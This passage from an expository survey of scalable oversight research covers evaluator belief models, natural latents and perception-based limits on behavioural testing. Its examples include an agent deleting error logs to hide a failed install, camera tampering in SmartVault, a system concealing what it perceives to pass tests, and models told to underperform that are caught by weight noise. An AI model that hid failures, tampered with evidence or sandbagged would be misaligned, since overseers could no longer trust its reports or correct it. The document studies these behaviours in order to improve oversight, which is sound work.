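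In an older post, the Alignment Research Center described its focus as combining mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, with formal verification. We can infer that a mechanistic explanation is more like a proof of relative consistency than an interpretation. It could show an overseer that a certain kind of failure is unlikely, without restating the model's reasoning in human terms. Unlike a proof, it depends on presumptions that may be false. We still need human concepts to define a catastrophe precisely enough to estimate its probability, and Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

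### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from the problem that evaluators rate an AI system's behaviour on what they believe it did, and they can be mistaken. With a model of their beliefs, one may be able to infer what they value from their ratings, even if some of the beliefs are false.

For example, suppose an AI agent installs a program and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent may succeed, fail and leave an error message in the log, or fail and delete the message. The evaluator gives 9 points for a clean log and 0 for a log with an error. Taken at face value, these ratings make a hidden failure as good as a success. But if the evaluator cares only about whether the program works, and takes a clean log to mean a 90% chance that it does, then the 9 points are 90% of the value of a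 working program. A working program is therefore worth 10 points, and a hidden failure is worth 0.

The ratings are ambiguous if the evaluator might also value a clean log for its own sake. A working program could be worth 10 points and a clean log 0, or a working program 0 and a clean log 9. Both possibilities predict the same ratings, but a hidden failure is worth 0 in the first case and 9 in the second. A belief model is complete if any two sets of values that predict the same ratings also give the same true worth to every behaviour, meaning its worth to an evaluator who knew what had happened.

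Nobody knows exactly which concepts and beliefs an evaluator has. Lang and Forré therefore allow a different belief model to stand in for the real one, as long as it covers it. Model M covers the evaluator's own belief model if, for every set of values the evaluator might hold, M has a set of values that

- gives every behaviour the same true worth, and
- predicts the same rating for everything the evaluator might observe.

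Their theorem is that if M covers the evaluator's belief model and is complete, then any values in M that reproduce the evaluator's ratings give every behaviour its true worth. Because M covers the belief model, at least one set of values in M gives both the evaluator's ratings and the true worth of every behaviour. Every other set in M that gives the same ratings must then give the same worth, since M is complete.

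M covers the evaluator's model if each of the evaluator's concepts is a weighted sum of M's concepts, with the same weights for what really happened and for what the evaluator believes happened, and if M allows the corresponding values. For example, M might have the separate concepts "works quickly" and "works slowly", which add up to the evaluator's concept "works". But a more detailed model is less likely to be complete. If the evaluator considers fast and slow programs equally likely, we can infer from the 9 points only that the two are worth 20 points in total. They could be worth 10 each, or 20 and 0, unless M rules out such differences.

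Lang and Forré's preliminary proposal is to adapt a large AI model to mimic the evaluator's beliefs, and to use its internal representations as the concepts of M. The adapted model would be something like ELK's human simulator, which predicts what a human would conclude. Those predictions are harmful if the system reports them as the truth, but here they would help in working out what the human's ratings mean.

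Covering resembles interpretation because everything the evaluator might value needs a counterpart in M. Applying the comparison to oversight is an inference, but it suggests that the more capable system could translate by representing the human's concepts, so the human would not have to represent the system's. However, T can show that it interprets a finitely axiomatised theory by proving the translations of that theory's axioms, and nothing similar establishes covering. Knowing that M covers someone's beliefs would require knowing a lot about those beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

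### Concepts that two reasoners are bound to share

The methods so far need a translation specific to each model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure that a translation exists before knowing how the other agent thinks. They respond to a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures.

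Suppose that Alice and Bob both predict two observations, X₁ and X₂, and that each uses an unobserved quantity, or latent, to explain how the observations are related. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations.
- **Mediation.** For an agent who knows the value of its own latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone determines its value. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. You can work out the temperature almost exactly from either part. Once you know the temperature, the details of one part give you almost no help in predicting the details of the other. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

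Under the two assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, each observation determines its value, so the two observations share that information. By mediation, Bob's latent accounts for everything the observations share, so it must determine Alice's. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as the latent, because once X₁ is known, learning it again adds nothing about X₂. He could also use X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases, then X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is redundancy. It also follows that two natural latents for the same observations determine each other.

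In practice the conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. They measure uncertainty in bits, where the outcome of a fair coin toss has one bit. If the mediation error is at most a bits and the redundancy error is at most b bits, someone who knows Bob's latent has, on average, at most a + 2b bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Their example is a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Bob's latent is the chance of heads, and Alice's is whether most flips in the first batch were heads. Given the chance of heads, the two batches are independent, so a is 0. The second batch almost always has the same majority as the first, and b is about 0.058. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation halves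 this.

The figure is an average, and most of the uncertainty comes from coins that land heads close to half the time. For such a coin, knowing the chance of heads barely helps us tell which side came up more often in the first batch. We can infer that an overseer's guarantee about a concept could be very good on average and still fail in rare, important cases. In the SmartVault, the camera picture usually shows whether the diamond is there, but not if someone has tampered with the camera. If tampering is rare, redundancy holds well on average but fails in the cases that matter most. An AI system that searches for actions with good-looking results could also make tampering more common.

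Some pairs of observations have no exact natural latent. Suppose two yes-or-no signals agree 80% of the time, and all four combinations occur. Any quantity that each signal determines on its own must have the same value in every combination, so it can't explain why the signals usually agree.

Two natural latents that determine each other resemble theories whose translations can be undone. This comparison is an inference, and it holds only for the values of particular quantities. An interpretation covers every statement in a theory's language, while a natural latent supports the translation of a single concept. The theorem also doesn't identify the function Bob needs, so somebody still has to find it. And it applies only when Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, whereas an overseer is often interested in a system because it predicts better than the overseer does.

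### Judging a system that draws finer distinctions

If no translation is available, an overseer can still test how a system behaves. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks what such tests can establish when the evaluator and the system detect different things.

In this theory, an agent's reply depends on an input only through how the agent perceives it. Inputs that an agent cannot tell apart form a cell, and its cells partition the set of inputs. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can. If each agent can tell apart some pair that the other confuses, neither is at least as sharp as the other.

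A test specifies a set of acceptable replies for each input. An evaluator can grade a test if inputs that it cannot tell apart have the same acceptable replies. In the echo test, the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that it cannot distinguish from what it sent. The theory has two main theorems:

- **Emulation from above.** If a system is at least as sharp as the evaluator, it can pass every test the evaluator can grade, as long as every input has an acceptable reply. It can also behave exactly like a system that draws only the evaluator's distinctions.
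- **Detection from below.** If a system confuses two inputs that have no acceptable reply in common, and the evaluator tries both, the system fails on at least one of them.

The first theorem holds because the sharper system works out which of the evaluator's cells an input belongs to and ignores any finer detail. The second holds because the system must give both inputs the same reply, and no reply is acceptable for both.

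A reduced version of Mahran's example has four inputs. Each is a solution to a problem, with the answer 3 or 8 and valid or flawed reasoning. The evaluator reads only the answer, so it sorts the inputs into two cells, one for each answer. It gives the echo test to three systems.

| What the system reads | Replies to the two solutions with answer 3 | Replies to the two solutions with answer 8 | Result |
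|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and reasoning, but it conceals the second | "valid, 3" both times | "valid, 8" both times | Passes |
| Only the answer | "valid, 3" both times | "valid, 8" both times | Passes |
| Only the reasoning | "valid, 3" and "flawed, 3" | "valid, 3" and "flawed, 3" | Passes on answer 3, fails on answer 8 |

A pass shows that a system can tell 3 from 8, but not that this is all it can tell apart, since the first two systems give identical replies. In general, if the evaluator tries every input, a pass establishes a minimum for what a system can distinguish, but never a maximum. Failure does not show that a system is worse overall, since the third system fails but notices flaws that the evaluator misses. An evaluator that treated failure as a sign of concealment would accuse the honest third system and clear the dishonest first one.

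Adding a second evaluator that reads only the reasoning raises the minimum, because the two evaluators together can distinguish all four inputs. The first system can now show that it reads the reasoning by replying truthfully. If it still conceals this, it fails on the flawed solutions just as the second system does, and the evaluators cannot tell concealment from inability. An extra evaluator helps only if it distinguishes a pair of inputs that every other evaluator confuses.

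Mahran extends the result to tools that read a model's activations. If such a tool gives different readings for two inputs, the model represents them differently, but it may also do so when the readings are the same, unless the tool preserves everything in the activations it reads. Mahran suggests that the difficulty in ELK can likewise come from the overseer, when the questions depend on distinctions the overseer does not draw.

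The theory is highly idealised, since nobody can try every input and real perception is a matter of degree. A system that replies at random may also pass the test, although it has at most a one in four chance of giving acceptable echoes for both members of a pair it confuses. Passing also doesn't show that a system can use the differences it notices, because a program that can only copy its input passes every echo test.

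An agent that draws finer distinctions can simulate one that draws coarser ones, much as a theory can simulate any theory whose axioms it already has. We can infer that the difference between existence claims and universal claims also carries over. A single demonstration can show that a system has an ability, but the claim that it lacks one covers everything it might ever do. Mahran's limit applies to evaluators that see only behaviour, so it does not rule out a proof from the system's weights that the system lacks an ability, and a less capable overseer could check such a proof. The limit also gives little support to the argument that a supervisor must be as capable as the system it supervises, because even an evaluator that draws equally fine distinctions could not use behaviour to tell a perfect imitation of a weaker system from the real thing.

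Changing a system can reveal things about it that testing alone does not. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of language models. Noise normally makes a model worse, but when the researchers had told the models to underperform, it significantly raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and test. A likely reason is that the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the underlying ability. The theorem about perfect imitation does not rule this out, because it applies to a fixed system, and altering a model's weights produces a different system.
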